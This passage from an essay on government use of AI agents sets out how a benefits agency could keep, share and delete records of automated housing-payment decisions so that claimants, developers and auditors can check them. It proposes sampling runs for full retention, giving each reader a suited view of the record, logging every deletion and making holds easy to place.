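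Keeping fuller records of higher-stakes decisions suits the housing case better. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 decisions stop, reduce or refuse a payment. The agency keeps full records of all of these and of a random 5% of the other 90,000, for a total of 14,500. The random sample is necessary because an auditor who sees only suspensions can't tell whether the intake agent also misreads payslips when the payment continues.

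Whether to keep a full record has to depend on the effect on the person, because a rule that kept full records only of failed or unusual runs would have discarded this run's.

When the intake agent reads a payslip, though, nobody knows yet how the case will end, so the software has to record every run in full, keep the full records for perhaps 30 days, and then reduce those that don't qualify for full retention. Even a reduced record should contain the income figure, its period and its source, because a claimant whose payment continued may learn a year later that the agency wants some of it back.

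### Who reads what, and who deletes

*When Agents Act Unwatched* says that a full trace may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may leave out the evidence needed to challenge the decision. It therefore proposes tying each reader's view of the record to the same action identifier. If the claimant's letter carries that identifier, an auditor can go straight from the letter to the payment system's entry.

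| Reader | What they should see | What they can normally do without |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The reason, the income figure with its period and source, the software's part in the decision, who is responsible, and how and by when to object | The contractor's prompts and other people's data |
| Operator's staff | Open cases, waiting approvals, failed letters, warnings | Full traces of closed cases |
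| Developer | Template and model versions, errors, the assembled prompt with personal details masked | Names, addresses and bank accounts, unless a particular fault depends on them |
| Auditor | The full record of the chosen cases, including overrides, outside confirmations and the list of who has read them | Full text from cases outside the audit |

The claimant's view is the shortest, and an agency is likely to cut one detail too many from it, such as "for one month". Developers will sometimes need the real payslip, because masking can hide the fault they are looking for. The agency can then grant access to that one document for a few days and record who opened it and why.

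The team that runs the agents shouldn't control access or deletion, because auditors would be examining its work. A records manager in another department could apply the schedule and approve exceptions. The data protection officer, whom the GDPR requires public bodies to appoint, should advise and check. Letting the officer make these decisions would risk a conflict of interest, because they would then be monitoring their own choices. Before a record is deleted early, a second person from a different department should have to agree.

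Each deletion should leave a short entry with the identifiers of the records, the rule that applied, the date and the person responsible, but none of the deleted text. Without that entry, a scheduled deletion would look like any other gap in the records.

Placing a hold on a record should be much easier than deleting it. If the claimant's appeal arrives on the last afternoon of her one-year period, the clerk who opens it should be able to stop that night's deletion without asking anyone for permission.
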